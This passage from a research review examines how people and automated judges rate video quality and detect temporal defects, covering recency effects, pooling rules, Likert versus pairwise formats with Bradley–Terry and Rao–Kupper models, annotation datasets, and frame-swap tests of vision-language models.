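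Viewers' slider ratings lag behind changes in picture quality. Hamberg and de Ridder (1997), in *Continuous assessment of time-varying image quality*, first measured the lag with still images whose blur changed over time. They then cut a real video into short fragments and had people rate each one separately. The slider ratings matched the fragment ratings, but about one second late.

Earlier scenes can affect slider ratings for longer than that. In *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies*, Pinson and Wolf examined this at the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Twenty viewers in two groups rated a half-hour sequence made up mostly of eight- and nine-second clips, and each group saw the clips in a different order. If ratings depended only on the current picture, the two groups should have rated the same moment alike.

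The researchers predicted one group's rating from the other group's rating of the same moment, then checked whether adding earlier slider positions improved the prediction. Adding positions from up to about 14 seconds earlier improved it. From this and two other analyses, they concluded that viewers used at most the last 9 to 15 seconds.

That seems to conflict with the 26-second constant, and by more than the difference between the two numbers, because a moment still carries weight after one time constant has passed. With a constant of 26 seconds, a moment 15 seconds in the past still has 56 percent of its original weight. The constant would have to be about 5 seconds for the weight to fall to 5 percent by then.

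The two studies measured different things, though. A slider is supposed to show only current quality, so any influence from earlier scenes is an error, whereas a final score is supposed to cover the whole clip. Viewers could let earlier scenes influence their slider ratings for a few seconds too long and still forget much of the first minute when they give a final score.

The instructions may have widened the gap, because Pinson and Wolf encouraged viewers to respond to rapid changes. They warn that other instructions might give different results. They also suggest that the frequent scene changes might have prompted viewers to start afresh, but they found a similar limit in a continuous one-minute scene. The 26-second figure is more relevant to someone who scores a long clip at the end, because it describes final scores.

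### Slow recovery after a bad stretch

Viewers lower their ratings quickly when the picture gets worse but raise them slowly when it improves. Seshadrinathan and Bovik call this hysteresis. Pinson and Wolf's viewers seemed to need six to eight seconds to move the rating slider to the right place when a poor scene was followed by a very good one.

Part of that delay could come from operating the slider, but the asymmetry also appears without one. Rehman and Wang collected only one score per clip, and a large drop in quality between scenes lowered the score more than an equally large improvement raised it. A slider record is therefore a better guide to when a viewer first became dissatisfied than to when the fault ended.

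Several of these effects appear together in longer videos. In *Study of Temporal Effects on Subjective Video Quality of Experience* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2017), 56 people watched videos of at least a minute on a phone, some with drops in picture quality and some with stalls, where playback freezes while more data loads. Slider ratings fell sharply at a stall and recovered more slowly. The final scores often did not distinguish between patterns of faults, probably in part because viewers gave them after another 15 to 20 seconds of ordinary playback. The averaged slider ratings showed more differences, though for most patterns the researchers averaged only the ratings from after the faults began.

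The effect of early events did not always fade. When a video had stalled twice, even the most recent slider ratings predicted the final score poorly, which suggests that viewers still marked the video down for the earlier stalls.

In a later study, *Towards Perceptually Optimized End-to-end Adaptive Video Streaming* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2018), viewers watched videos of about 25 seconds. Slider ratings from the fifth second correlated with final scores at 0.58, compared with 0.94 for ratings taken 20 seconds later. Hysteresis inflates the second figure, so the gap exaggerates any recency effect. A slider position near the end partly reflects what the viewer saw earlier, so it can predict the final score even if viewers give the last few seconds no special weight.

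### Temporal pooling in automatic metrics

Many automatic video metrics score each frame and then combine the scores into one, a step called temporal pooling. The simplest rule is a plain average, and several others imitate the habits of human viewers. "Worst 10 percent" pooling averages only the lowest-scoring tenth of the frames. Seshadrinathan and Bovik's hysteresis pooling calculates a new score for each frame, giving 20 percent of the weight to the lowest score from the past two seconds and 80 percent to an average of the next two seconds that heavily favors low scores. It then averages the new scores over the clip.

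The table applies these rules to the 60-second clip from the worked example, in which quality is 100 except for two seconds at 40.

| Pooling rule | Human tendency it imitates | Defect near second 5 | Defect near second 55 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | None | 98 | 98 |
| Worst 10 percent | Weight of the worst moments | 80 | 80 |
| Recency weights (26 seconds), no cubing | Recency | 99 | 96 |
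| Hamberg and de Ridder | Recency and weight of the worst moments | 87 | 75 |
| Hysteresis pooling | Slow recovery | 96 | 96 |

Researchers mainly test whether a rule ranks clips in the same order as people's scores do, so its absolute numbers matter less. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Temporal Pooling Methods for Blind Video Quality Assessment*, ran this test with five metrics on two collections of amateur video. On one collection, no rule significantly outperformed the plain average. On the other, hysteresis pooling and two rules that stress low-quality frames raised the correlation with human scores by about 0.03 on average. The choice of rule can't matter much when quality barely changes within a clip, and the researchers suggest that quality varies more within clips in the second collection, which has more camera motion.

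Recency weights had little effect in either collection, but the clips lasted only 8 to 10 seconds, so the test is weak evidence about long videos. The test also did not include the cubing rule. The closest rule it included squared the quality scores rather than the impairments, which gives extra weight to the best frames instead of the worst.

Results for longer videos are mixed. Bampis and colleagues found that rules other than the plain average improved most metrics on videos without stalls, but the gains were not significant once they included videos with stalls. They also report that *To pool or not to pool* (Seufert, Slanina and colleagues, 2013) found that plain averaging worked best on longer videos, though it used only two source videos.

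Designers still build these tendencies into new metrics. *Peak-End-Net* (2026), a model that predicts how people will rate a video's visual appeal, gives extra weight to high points, low points and the ending. That makes sense for predicting human scores, but a metric meant to find defects has no reason to copy viewers' forgetting and discount early ones. *Orbia* (2026), a benchmark for generated video, instead scores five-second windows and reports both their average and how much of the first window's performance the later ones retain.

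### Flaws that a viewer must first notice

Most of the video studies used compression or streaming faults, such as a frozen picture, which viewers can notice as they happen without remembering earlier footage. A relational flaw, which is a mismatch between moments, affects the score only if the viewer notices the mismatch, and models of how people weigh impairments don't cover whether they notice it.

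Suppose an object vanishes near the end of a clip, and raters who notice it lower their scores by 25 points. If only four in ten notice, the average score falls by 10 points, just as it would if every rater had noticed a minor blemish and taken off 10 points. Collecting more ratings would make the average more precise, but the average still would not show whether some raters saw a serious flaw or all of them saw a minor one.

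It is also unclear when the fading should start. If one of two footballs disappears at second 5 and returns at second 55, one viewer may notice the loss and another only the return. If both give their scores at second 60, the same flaw is 55 seconds old for the first viewer and 5 seconds old for the second. With gradual drift, the worst frame and the last frame can both look fine, so a rater who relies on the peak and the end has nothing to mark down.

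Pooling can't recover information that the frame scores leave out. If every frame of the football clip scores 98 on its own, all five rules in the table return 98. Comparing windows, as *Orbia* does, would reveal a gradual loss of sharpness, but it would miss one sharp face turning into another equally sharp one, because the image-quality scores would not fall.

A slider might help with flaws that viewers do notice, since Hands and Avons found that continuous rating removed the recency effect. But it also gives viewers something else to attend to. Pinson and Wolf mention that people may concentrate on moving the slider in the right direction and lose track of its position on the scale. We don't know whether this also makes them more likely to forget how many footballs there were.

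The inference is even weaker for agents, because none of these studies involved reading a trajectory. Someone who rates a session with an agent looks back on an experience, so the most frustrating exchange and the closing message may well weigh heavily in the rating. But the user of the analysis agent that dropped incomplete records at step 14 had no unpleasant moment to remember, and the run ended with a clear answer.

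## Likert ratings and pairwise comparisons

A rater who gives a clip 3 out of 5 compares it with a private idea of what a 3 looks like. That idea has to stay the same from the first clip to the last, and averages mean more if other raters share it, which they often don't. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts rated Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. Each expert's average score fell between 2.30 and 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 in 10 percent of cases and another in 81 percent. Some of these differences may come from the paintings, because the experts worked in three panels that each saw different ones. But all the experts had studied reference paintings for the scale beforehand, which should have narrowed the spread.

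In a pairwise comparison, the rater decides which clip is better without using a scale, but has to keep more in mind. If the clips play side by side, the rater has to divide attention between them, and if they play one after the other, remember the first. Relational flaws make this harder. To decide which of two clips keeps its footballs more consistent, a rater has to compare two moments within each clip and then compare the results.

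Allowing ties also reintroduces private standards, since each rater decides how similar two items must be to count as equal. Among Zhao and colleagues' experts, the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7 percent.

Comparing two trajectories is probably even harder. Two agents may take different routes through the same task, so step 14 of one run may have no counterpart in the other. And someone who has to accept or reject an agent's work usually has only one run to look at. They could know that it was better than some other run and still not know whether the 75 percent renewal figure is safe to use.

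### From answers to model scores

With Likert ratings, a video model's score is usually the average of its clips' mean opinion scores. With pairwise comparisons, the simplest score is the win rate, but this depends on the opponents. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* that a model that mostly meets strong opponents can have a lower win rate than a worse model that mostly meets weak ones.

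The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each video model a strength, p. The probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A model of strength 2 should beat one of strength 1 in 67 percent of comparisons and one of strength 4 in 33 percent. Its overall win rate depends on how often it meets each opponent and could fall anywhere between those figures, but its strength stays at 2.

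Bradley–Terry has no place for ties. The Rao–Kupper model adds a tolerance, θ, which is at least 1 and grows with raters' readiness to call two clips equal:

P(i wins) = p_i / (p_i + θp_j)

P(j wins) = p_j / (θp_i + p_j)

P(tie) = p_i × p_j × (θ² − 1) / [(p_i + θp_j) × (θp_i + p_j)]

For strengths of 2 and 1 and a tolerance of 1.5, the stronger model's results are:

wins = 2 / (2 + 1.5) = 57 percent

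losses = 1 / (3 + 1) = 25 percent

ties = 2 × 1.25 / (3.5 × 4) = 18 percent

With a tolerance of 1, ties disappear and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Researchers choose the strengths and tolerance that make the observed counts most likely. With two models, they can do this by hand. Suppose 100 comparisons produce 57 wins, 25 losses and 18 ties for model i against model j. The odds of a win are 57/43, or 1.33, which estimates p_i/(θp_j). The odds of avoiding a loss are 75/25, or 3, which estimates θp_i/p_j. Multiplying the two gives the square of the strength ratio, about 4, so model i is about twice as strong as model j. Dividing the second by the first gives the square of the tolerance, about 2.26, so θ is about 1.5. With more models, a computer searches for the best fit.

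A common shortcut is to count each tie as half a win for each side and then fit Bradley–Terry. In the example, this gives 66 wins to 34 and a strength ratio of 1.94, which is almost the same. However, the fitted strengths no longer show how often raters saw no difference.

Both models have two limitations that matter for finding flaws. First, only the ratios between strengths affect the probabilities, so doubling every strength changes nothing, and a table of strengths can't show whether the video models are all good or all bad. Second, both describe each video model with a single number. If raters prefer A to B for its sharpness, B to C for its steady objects and C to A for its natural motion, no set of strengths can fit all three preferences. Such circular preferences made up at most 4.5 percent of any expert's triples in Zhao and colleagues' study, but those experts judged one aspect of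 a painting at a time.

### The T2VHE study and rater training

Zhang and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper model in T2VHE, a standard procedure for having people evaluate generated video. The five video models in their 2024 study have long been superseded, but the study shows how researchers worked at the time. The team surveyed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016. Nearly 70 percent of the papers that used human raters had them compare outputs, while 17 papers used Likert scales with three or five points. Researchers trained laboratory-recruited raters in only eight papers and checked whether raters agreed in only two.

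For their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired the five models' videos in every possible way for each of 200 prompts, which gave 2,000 pairs. Five people from each of three groups judged every pair: trained crowd workers, untrained laboratory recruits and trained laboratory recruits. The training consisted of written guidance and worked examples for each question. For "temporal quality", raters chose the video with better consistency and less flickering. The guidance was to check whether the subject and background kept their appearance and whether fine details stayed stable.

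Krippendorff's alpha was higher among the trained recruits than among the untrained ones, at 0.288 versus 0.178 for temporal quality and 0.321 versus 0.164 for motion quality. The trained recruits ranked the models in the same order as the crowd workers. For temporal quality, the untrained recruits' ranking differed from the crowd workers' only in the order of the last two models.

Zhang and colleagues think that the untrained recruits each interpreted the questions differently. That fits the results, though with five recruits per group, individual differences or practice may have contributed. An alpha of 0.288 is still low, and higher agreement doesn't show that the trained recruits caught more flaws. The temporal quality question also combined a relational flaw (a subject that changes) with flicker, which is easier to see, so raters could have agreed on the flicker alone.

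Every rater in the experiment compared pairs. The researchers chose this format because earlier work had described absolute scores as noisier. They did not collect Likert ratings, so their results don't show that comparisons are better.

### Two formats in MSBench

*MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) collected both Likert ratings and pairwise comparisons of multi-shot videos made by 14 systems. Such videos are prone to relational flaws because a character's clothes or a room's furniture can change at a cut.

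Five raters scored videos from 1 to 5 on separate items. On the item for consistent people, animals and objects, a 1 meant something had turned into a different thing or fallen apart, and a 3 meant it was still recognisable but at least one key attribute had clearly changed. Raters were told to ignore differences that a new viewpoint or lighting could explain. Separately, three raters saw pairs of videos made from the same script and chose the better one overall or called them about equal. They judged 540 pairs, but only 30 went to all three raters.

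The intraclass correlations for the ratings ran from 0.68 for aesthetic quality to 0.97 for transitions between shots. For the overall comparisons, kappa was 0.36. This looks like a clear win for ratings, but the first figures describe an average of five raters and the second describes single raters. For k raters with independent errors, the conversion is

single-rater value = average value / [k − (k − 1) × average value]

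For aesthetic quality, this gives 0.68 / (5 − 4 × 0.68), or about 0.30. The same conversion turns 0.76 for consistent backgrounds into 0.39, 0.81 for consistent people and objects into 0.46, and 0.87 for consistent faces into 0.57.

Even these converted values don't show which format is better. The raters scored videos on named items but compared them on overall quality, and the two tasks used different sets of videos. The statistics also treat disagreement differently. An intraclass correlation penalises a 3 against a 4 less than a 3 against a 5, while the kappa used here penalises a tie against a win as much as a win against a loss. The kappa is also based on only 30 shared pairs. All three raters agreed on 19 of them, or 63 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 78 percent.

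### Tests of both formats on the same items

A fair test has the same people judge the same items in both formats. Zhao and colleagues did this with 150 paintings in three categories. Five experts per category rated each painting on five aspects, such as composition and use of colour. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings.

To compare the two formats directly, the researchers converted the ratings into implied choices. A painting rated 4 beats one rated 3, and two paintings rated 3 tie. On the same pairs, kappa was 0.373 for the real comparisons and 0.306 for the implied ones. All five experts agreed on 42 percent of the real comparisons and 29 percent of the implied ones.

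The advantage is modest, and some of it may not come from comparing. When 50 paintings are rated on a five-point scale, many get the same score, and a small difference in standards can turn an implied tie into an implied win. A finer scale might close some of the gap. The experts also already knew the paintings when they compared them, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this may have had an effect.

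The comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7. One expert's comparisons produced a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. For ratings, the correlation was 0.79 with one expert and 0.91 with three, whose ratings together took about a fifth as long as one expert's comparisons. These figures are only roughly comparable, because each format has its own reference ranking, which includes the experts under test. The study also used about half of all possible pairs, and a trial with an AI judge suggested that fewer pairs would have given nearly the same ranking. Still, comparisons seem unlikely to have been more efficient than ratings from more experts.

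Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested three formats on text. Professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or simply chose the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats. Krippendorff's alpha for which translation was better came out as follows:

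| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Choosing the better of two translations cost about a third less than marking errors in one translation at a time, but barely improved agreement between raters. Agreement rose noticeably only when raters marked errors in two translations side by side, and only for German. Song and colleagues suggest that raters who only choose have to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities at once, while marking errors makes the decision clearer.

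Length may also matter. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest for the shortest third of the passages. The passages averaged about 32 English words in one language pair and 72 in the other. If comparing gets harder over that range, any advantage of side-by-side comparison could be smaller for trajectories of tens of thousands of words, though this extrapolates far beyond the lengths tested.

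For video, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, had professional raters give both 1-to-5 scores and preferences for 108,000 short clips. They then trained one kind of reward model (a predictor of human judgments) on the scores and another on the preferences. The preference-based models were more accurate with every amount of training data. But the researchers measured accuracy on held-out preferences, which those models were trained to predict. The gap might have been smaller or reversed on held-out scores.

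The same study gives a more convincing reason to use comparisons. Raters could often see a difference between two clips they had scored the same, which a five-point scale cannot record. But forcing raters to choose between clips that look equally good to them adds noise, as *SoliReward* (2025) notes. Liu, Liu and colleagues allowed ties and found that a model trained with them gave tied clips similar scores, while a standard Bradley–Terry model often scored such clips far apart.

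Agreement on comparisons also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers choose. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters who compared how well captions matched images reached a kappa of 0.85, partly because many pairs differed widely in quality. A high kappa on easy pairs is weak evidence that raters would agree about two good video clips when a football briefly disappears in one of them.

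These tests suggest that comparisons make raters somewhat more consistent, especially when the differences are small and the scale is coarse. The tests measured agreement or the prediction of preferences, and none measured how many planted relational flaws raters caught.

### What comparisons hide

Suppose raters compare clips from two video models only on whether objects vanish. They notice every vanishing object, and they call a tie when both clips are sound or both are flawed. Each model loses an object in 10 percent of its clips, independently of the other. The first model wins when its clip is sound and the second's is flawed, which happens in 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent, of comparisons. The second model also wins 9 percent, and the other 82 percent are ties.

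Now suppose that each model loses an object in 90 percent of its clips. The first model again wins 0.1 × 0.9, or 9 percent, of the comparisons, the second wins 9 percent, and 82 percent are ties. These results are identical to those for the earlier pair, even though those models are fairly reliable and these usually fail. No statistical model can recover the difference from these votes, but asking raters whether an object vanishes in each clip would reveal it.

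This matters in practice when all the models share a weakness. *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026), a test of systems that generate video with sound, automatically measured how well faces kept their identity, and the best system scored 57 out of 100. When raters compare two such systems on facial consistency, the winning clip may well contain an unstable face too.

Missed flaws make comparisons harder to interpret, just as they do average scores. Suppose two clips are equally good except that a ball vanishes in one of them, and four raters in ten notice. If raters have to choose, those four pick the flawless clip and the other six guess, so the flawless clip gets about 70 percent of the votes. A Bradley–Terry model would treat this result the same as a mild preference shared by all raters. If ties were allowed, the flawless clip would get 40 percent wins and 60 percent ties, which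 would at least show that most raters saw no difference.

A more obvious difference can also outweigh a relational flaw. If the clip with the missing ball has smoother motion, a rater may notice the flaw and still prefer that clip. An overall Likert rating has the same weakness because it also combines all of a clip's qualities into one answer.

MSBench gives some indication of what drives overall preferences. Huang and colleagues looked for the weights on the four parts of their automatic score that best reproduced the raters' choices. Motion and adherence to the script each got 0.41, visual quality got 0.10, and consistency across shots got 0.08. The low weight for consistency may not mean that the raters cared little whether people and places stayed the same, because the four parts overlap. For example, leaving out adherence to the script did not weaken the match with the raters' ranking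 of the systems, despite its large weight. The weights also depend on how well the automatic measure detects inconsistency, and it may not detect the same inconsistencies the raters saw. The low weight for visual quality counts against the idea that people simply choose the sharper picture.

Raters who compare two outputs side by side can still record flaws that both share, provided they mark the errors in each. If they only choose the better output, shared errors go unrecorded. In Song and colleagues' study, translators who marked errors side by side were much more consistent about errors that occurred in both translations. For Chinese to English, they marked the same words as wrong in 68 percent of such cases, compared with 27 percent when they worked on one translation at a time. For English to German, the figures were 79 and 45 percent.

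### Viewing order and the number of pairs

An option's position can influence whether people choose it. Each expert in Zhao and colleagues' study preferred the painting labelled A in more than half of the comparisons (52.8 to 70.0 percent). If the labels were assigned at random, this would be a considerable bias. Alternatively, the better painting may have come first more often.

Order may matter in other ways when raters watch clips or read trajectories one after the other. The second clip is fresher in memory, though the research on recency concerned moments within a clip rather than whole clips. Raters can also learn from the first what to look for. A rater who finds in one trajectory that the agent dropped incomplete records will probably check for this in the next, and so judge the second run more strictly. If the flaw is easier to spot in one run than in the other, reversing the order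 could change the verdict.

Researchers can balance the order so that no system benefits overall. In MSBench, each system appeared on the left in 49 to 51 percent of its pairs, and raters had to play both videos to the end before answering. Balancing keeps position from favoring a system in the ranking, but individual choices may still depend on position. Collecting each judgment in both orders would expose such cases but take up to twice the work. *Think Before You Score* (2026) mentions this extra work as one reason to train image generators with single scores instead of comparisons.

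The main drawback of comparisons is the number of pairs. N models give N(N − 1)/2 pairs per prompt, so 9 models give 36 pairs and 14 give 91. MSBench had 250 scripts for all 14 models and 50 longer scripts for nine of them. Rating every video once would take 3,950 judgments, while comparing every pair once would take 24,550. Huang and colleagues used 540 pairs, about 2 percent of the total.

Such sparse sampling can work because Bradley–Terry and Rao–Kupper connect models through shared opponents. If A has been compared with B, and B with C, the strengths imply a result for A against C. Zhang and colleagues went further and chose pairs as the results came in. Their procedure tended to skip pairs of models that already differed widely in strength, and stopped when the ranking had settled. Each rater judged an average of 1,068 pairs instead of 2,000, and the final ranking stayed the same.

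Most of the skipped pairs involved Gen2, the strongest model. Skipping them makes sense for a ranking, since Gen2 was clearly ahead, but it is a drawback for finding flaws because raters spend less time on clips from the model people are most likely to use.

### Mixed designs and questions about one flaw

Ratings and comparisons can make up for each other's weaknesses. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) explains that once raters have compared item A with item B, a new rating of B also provides information about A. Without any comparisons, that rating would not change the estimate for A.

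Zhao and colleagues used this to build a combined score. The comparisons determined the order of the paintings, and a few paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on tied that order to the 1-to-5 scale. Two statistical methods then gave scores that differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without using those paintings to set the scale. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) similarly recommends that automated judges use comparisons for close candidates and single scores where the scale matters.

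Likert ratings and pairwise comparisons sometimes contradict each other. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), raters both scored videos and compared them. When the scores clearly favoured one video and the comparison favoured the other, the researchers relied on the scores. This assumes that the comparison was wrong, but the scores could be wrong instead, for example if a rater notices that an object has gone missing only after seeing a second clip in which it remains.

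In AVGen-Bench, ten expert raters judged the same 85 tasks. They scored single outputs on written text and musical pitch, and compared outputs on faces, speech, physical plausibility and overall match with the prompt. Kappa was 0.91 for text, 0.32 for pitch, and between 0.85 and 0.93 for the four comparisons.

These figures don't compare the two formats directly, because each question was asked in only one of them. Agreement on pitch, for instance, was low partly because every system failed at it, so nearly all scores were at the bottom of the scale. The 0.85 for facial consistency is far above the alpha of 0.288 for temporal quality in T2VHE, although both came from pairwise comparisons. Expert raters, a narrower question or larger differences between the clips could each explain the gap.

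The narrower question may have helped. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the advantage of comparisons over ratings was largest for overall quality and smallest for use of colour. Raters may benefit most from a direct comparison when the question is vague, so a precise question may reduce the need for one.

The table shows what different questions would record for two invented pairs of clips, assuming that the rater notices everything.

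| Question | One clip is sharp but loses a football; the other is blurry but keeps both | Both clips lose a football and are otherwise alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How good is each clip, from 1 to 5? | Perhaps 3 and 3 | Perhaps 3 and 3 |
| Which clip is better overall? | Depends on how the rater weighs blur against the ball | Tie |
| Which clip keeps its objects more consistent? | The blurry one | Tie |
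| Does an object vanish without explanation in each clip? | Yes for the sharp clip, no for the blurry one | Yes for both |

Only the last question records the flaw itself in both cases. Researchers can also check the answers against planted flaws and count hits, misses and false alarms, which they can't do with an overall score. A 1-to-5 item with clear descriptions, such as MSBench's item for consistent people and objects, comes close and also records how serious the flaw is.

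Percent agreement, the usual measure, can overstate how reliable yes-or-no questions are. *SoliReward* cites about 89 percent agreement for an earlier system that broke video quality down into such questions. Two raters who each answered "no" at random 94 percent of the time would agree about as often.

A question about one flaw also directs attention to that flaw, so a rater counting footballs may overlook a face that slowly changes. Whoever writes the question also has to think of the flaw in advance. A reviewer asked whether the renewal figure covers all customers has a good reason to look for step 14, but the question's writer must already have suspected that records could go missing.

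## How viewers and automated judges detect defects between video frames

An overall score or preference doesn't record where in a clip a defect was. Some researchers therefore ask people to mark where on the screen and when each defect appears. Others give automated judges videos with known flaws or brief events and count how many the judges find.

### Labels for where and when

For *GeneVA*, Kang, Silva and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers label 16,356 videos that three video models had made from 5,452 prompts. The clips averaged 3.2 seconds. Each worker watched a three-minute tutorial, and each clip played to the end before the worker could mark anything. Workers could then move back and forth through the clip. They assigned each defect to one of five categories (shape, motion, physics, visual artifacts or other) and described it in words. They also drew a box around it in the frames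 where it began and ended, and the software filled in the boxes for the frames between. Finally, they rated the clip's visual quality and its match with the prompt from 1 to 7.

The researchers allowed at most five defects per clip because they wanted workers to report what a typical user would notice. In a pilot, participants had interpreted "defect" inconsistently. Workers made 16,451 annotations, an average of about one per clip, which was far below the limit. They marked around 1.5 defects in clips that didn't match the prompt and around 1 in clips that did, either because the mismatched clips were worse or because the mismatch made people look harder.

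Clips with higher quality ratings tended to have less of their area and running time inside boxes, but the correlation was only −0.26. The rating accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in how much of a clip people marked.

For *Learning Human-Perceived Fakeness in AI-Generated Videos via Multimodal LLMs*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had expert annotators inspect clips much more closely, going frame by frame through 3,318 clips from seven video generators. The annotators drew boxes around each defect and marked its start and end, and for 63 percent of defects they also wrote an explanation. The resulting dataset, DeeptraceReward, has 4,334 labels, or 1.3 per clip. That is only slightly more than the crowd workers produced, but the clips differed. Fu and colleagues had already removed clips with severe faults throughout, as well as clips with little motion, in which people often can't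 tell that a scene is artificial. The annotators still couldn't tell that 6 percent of the remaining clips were artificial.

Nine kinds of defect make up 90 percent of the labels that have a category:

- objects that change shape, blur suddenly, vanish, merge or split
- objects that follow an impossible path, or that move when they should stay still
- extra objects, such as a third arm
- backgrounds that warp

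Several of these are relational flaws, since no single frame can show a ball vanishing or a chair sliding by itself. None is a slow change of identity, such as one face becoming another. The clips averaged only 5.7 seconds, which leaves little time for gradual drift.

The average label covers 4.0 of those 5.7 seconds. Brief defects may be rare in such clips, or annotators may miss them even when they go frame by frame. Annotators may also mark the whole action around a defect that lasts only a moment.

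Neither dataset shows how often two people would independently mark the same defect. Only one worker labelled each GeneVA clip. Fu and colleagues' annotators settled ambiguous cases by majority vote, and one or two others then reviewed each clip, but the researchers report no agreement statistic. They say annotators found it hard to tell an object that merges with another from one that disappears. Agreement may well be modest, since even trained raters in T2VHE had a low alpha for temporal quality.

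### From frames to an answer

A defect can get lost when software samples frames for an automated judge, when the judge converts those frames into tokens, or when the judge writes its answer.

If a defect begins at a random moment, the chance that at least one sampled frame falls within it is

chance = duration × frame rate (at most 1)

A defect lasting 0.1 seconds has a 50 percent chance of appearing in a sampled frame at 5 frames per second, the rate Tang and colleagues used to test video judges. The chance falls to 20 percent at 2 frames per second, which Fu and colleagues used for most of their models, and to 10 percent at 1 frame per second.

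Even when the sample includes the flawed frame, the judge may miss a flaw that shows only in comparison with the frames on either side. Direction of movement is harder to detect, because the judge needs two frames from within the movement. Sampling at 1 frame per second never captures two frames of a movement that lasts less than a second.

Limits on the number of frames can make the real sampling rate much lower than the nominal one. Suppose a judge samples 8 frames per second but accepts at most 128 frames, which covers 16 seconds of video. For a one-minute clip, the software has to spread the 128 frames over 60 seconds, or about 2.1 per second, and the chance of catching the 0.1-second defect drops from 80 to 21 percent.

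Converting frames into tokens also loses detail. If each token covered a square of 32 by 32 pixels, a 1280 by 720 frame would need about 900 tokens, and ten seconds of video at 5 frames per second would need about 45,000. To save computation, many models shrink the frames or merge neighbouring tokens. Tang and colleagues suspect that this suppresses defects in small areas of the picture, although they didn't test it separately.

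Some context from neighbouring frames helps. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector on a sample of their labelled clips and measured how well its boxes matched people's. Its average precision was 13 percent with five frames and 10 percent with one, compared with about 1 percent for random boxes. The five frames spanned only 0.4 seconds, so the detector could not have compared the beginning of a clip with its end.

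In Fu and colleagues' tests from 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 often recognised that a video was AI-generated without locating the defect that had revealed this to people. GPT-5 distinguished real from AI-generated videos with 90.7 percent accuracy, but its explanations of what was wrong scored 40.9 out of 100, and the boxes it drew around defects overlapped very little with the experts'. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate, at 92.9 percent, but in about 64 percent of cases it put its box around the entire frame.

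Fu and colleagues also measured how far each model's start time for the defect was from the experts', as a percentage of the clip's length. GPT-5 and most of the others scored 100, the worst possible result. The average label lasts 4.0 of 5.7 seconds, so the average defect must start within roughly the first 30 percent of the clip, and a model that always answered "0 seconds" would have an average error of about 30 at most. The scores of 100 therefore probably come from how the scoring handled the models' answers, rather than from bad guesses. By the same reasoning, the 21.9 scored by a model the researchers trained on their own labels may be little better than always answering zero.

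### Swapped frames

When a test gives the judge every frame, the judge's misses can't be explained by frame sampling. *What's the Catch?* (Hradil and Sánchez Villegas, August 2026) introduces such a test, called TimeCatch. It uses sequences of four to eight still images from four sources: simulated 3D objects that collide, flat shapes that collide, drives through traffic, and competitive dives. Three of the sources began as videos, and their images are at least a second apart.

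Swapping two neighbouring frames creates a relational flaw, because every image stays intact and only the order is wrong. Replacing one frame with random noise creates a local flaw. For each flaw, the models were asked whether a sequence contained it and, in sequences that all contained it, where it was. People answered only the questions about swaps. Of the five small open models in the main test, which had roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-VL-8B did best overall. The ranges below run from its worst source to its best.

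| Question | Qwen3-VL-8B | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Has noise replaced a frame? | 93.3 to 99.6% | Not tested |
| Which frame is noise? | 92.7 to 99.4% | Not tested |
| Are two frames in the wrong order? | 51.9 to 57.4% | 75.0 to 91.7% |
| Which two frames are in the wrong order? | 24.5 to 43.2% | 83.3 to 88.9% |

Guessing would give 50 percent on the yes-or-no questions. The highest score any model reached on detecting swaps was 57.4 percent, on dives, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 52.1 to 62.6. Most of the other results were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

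Hradil and Sánchez Villegas compare the models' scores for locating swaps with chance levels that are too low, which makes the scores look better than they are. Their levels, 4.3 to 13.2 percent, assume a guess among all pairs of frames, but the prompt told the models that the swapped frames were neighbours. The sequences of 3D objects average 7.5 frames, or about 6.5 neighbouring pairs, so a random guess among those pairs would be right about 15 percent of the time. For the dives, which average 4.5 frames, it would be right almost 30 percent of the time. On both sources, four of the five models scored near or below these levels. Only Qwen3-VL-8B did clearly better, with 25.6 percent on the 3D objects and 43.2 percent on the dives, even though it tended to name the second position wherever the swap was.

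The noise test shows that the models could process a sequence and pick out an odd frame. But pure noise is much easier to spot than a six-fingered hand, so, as the researchers acknowledge, part of the gap between the two tests' results may reflect how obvious the flaws were.

In longer sequences of up to 16 frames, swap detection remained near chance and noise detection remained high, though the models became worse at identifying which frame was noise. The two conflicting frames were still next to each other, so the test doesn't show what happens when a mismatch spans a longer time, as when a face slowly changes.

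Hradil and Sánchez Villegas tested four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were somewhat better at detecting swaps, with the improvement mainly between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Locating the swap improved less consistently. The researchers tested no proprietary models, so the near-chance results may not apply to the largest judges.

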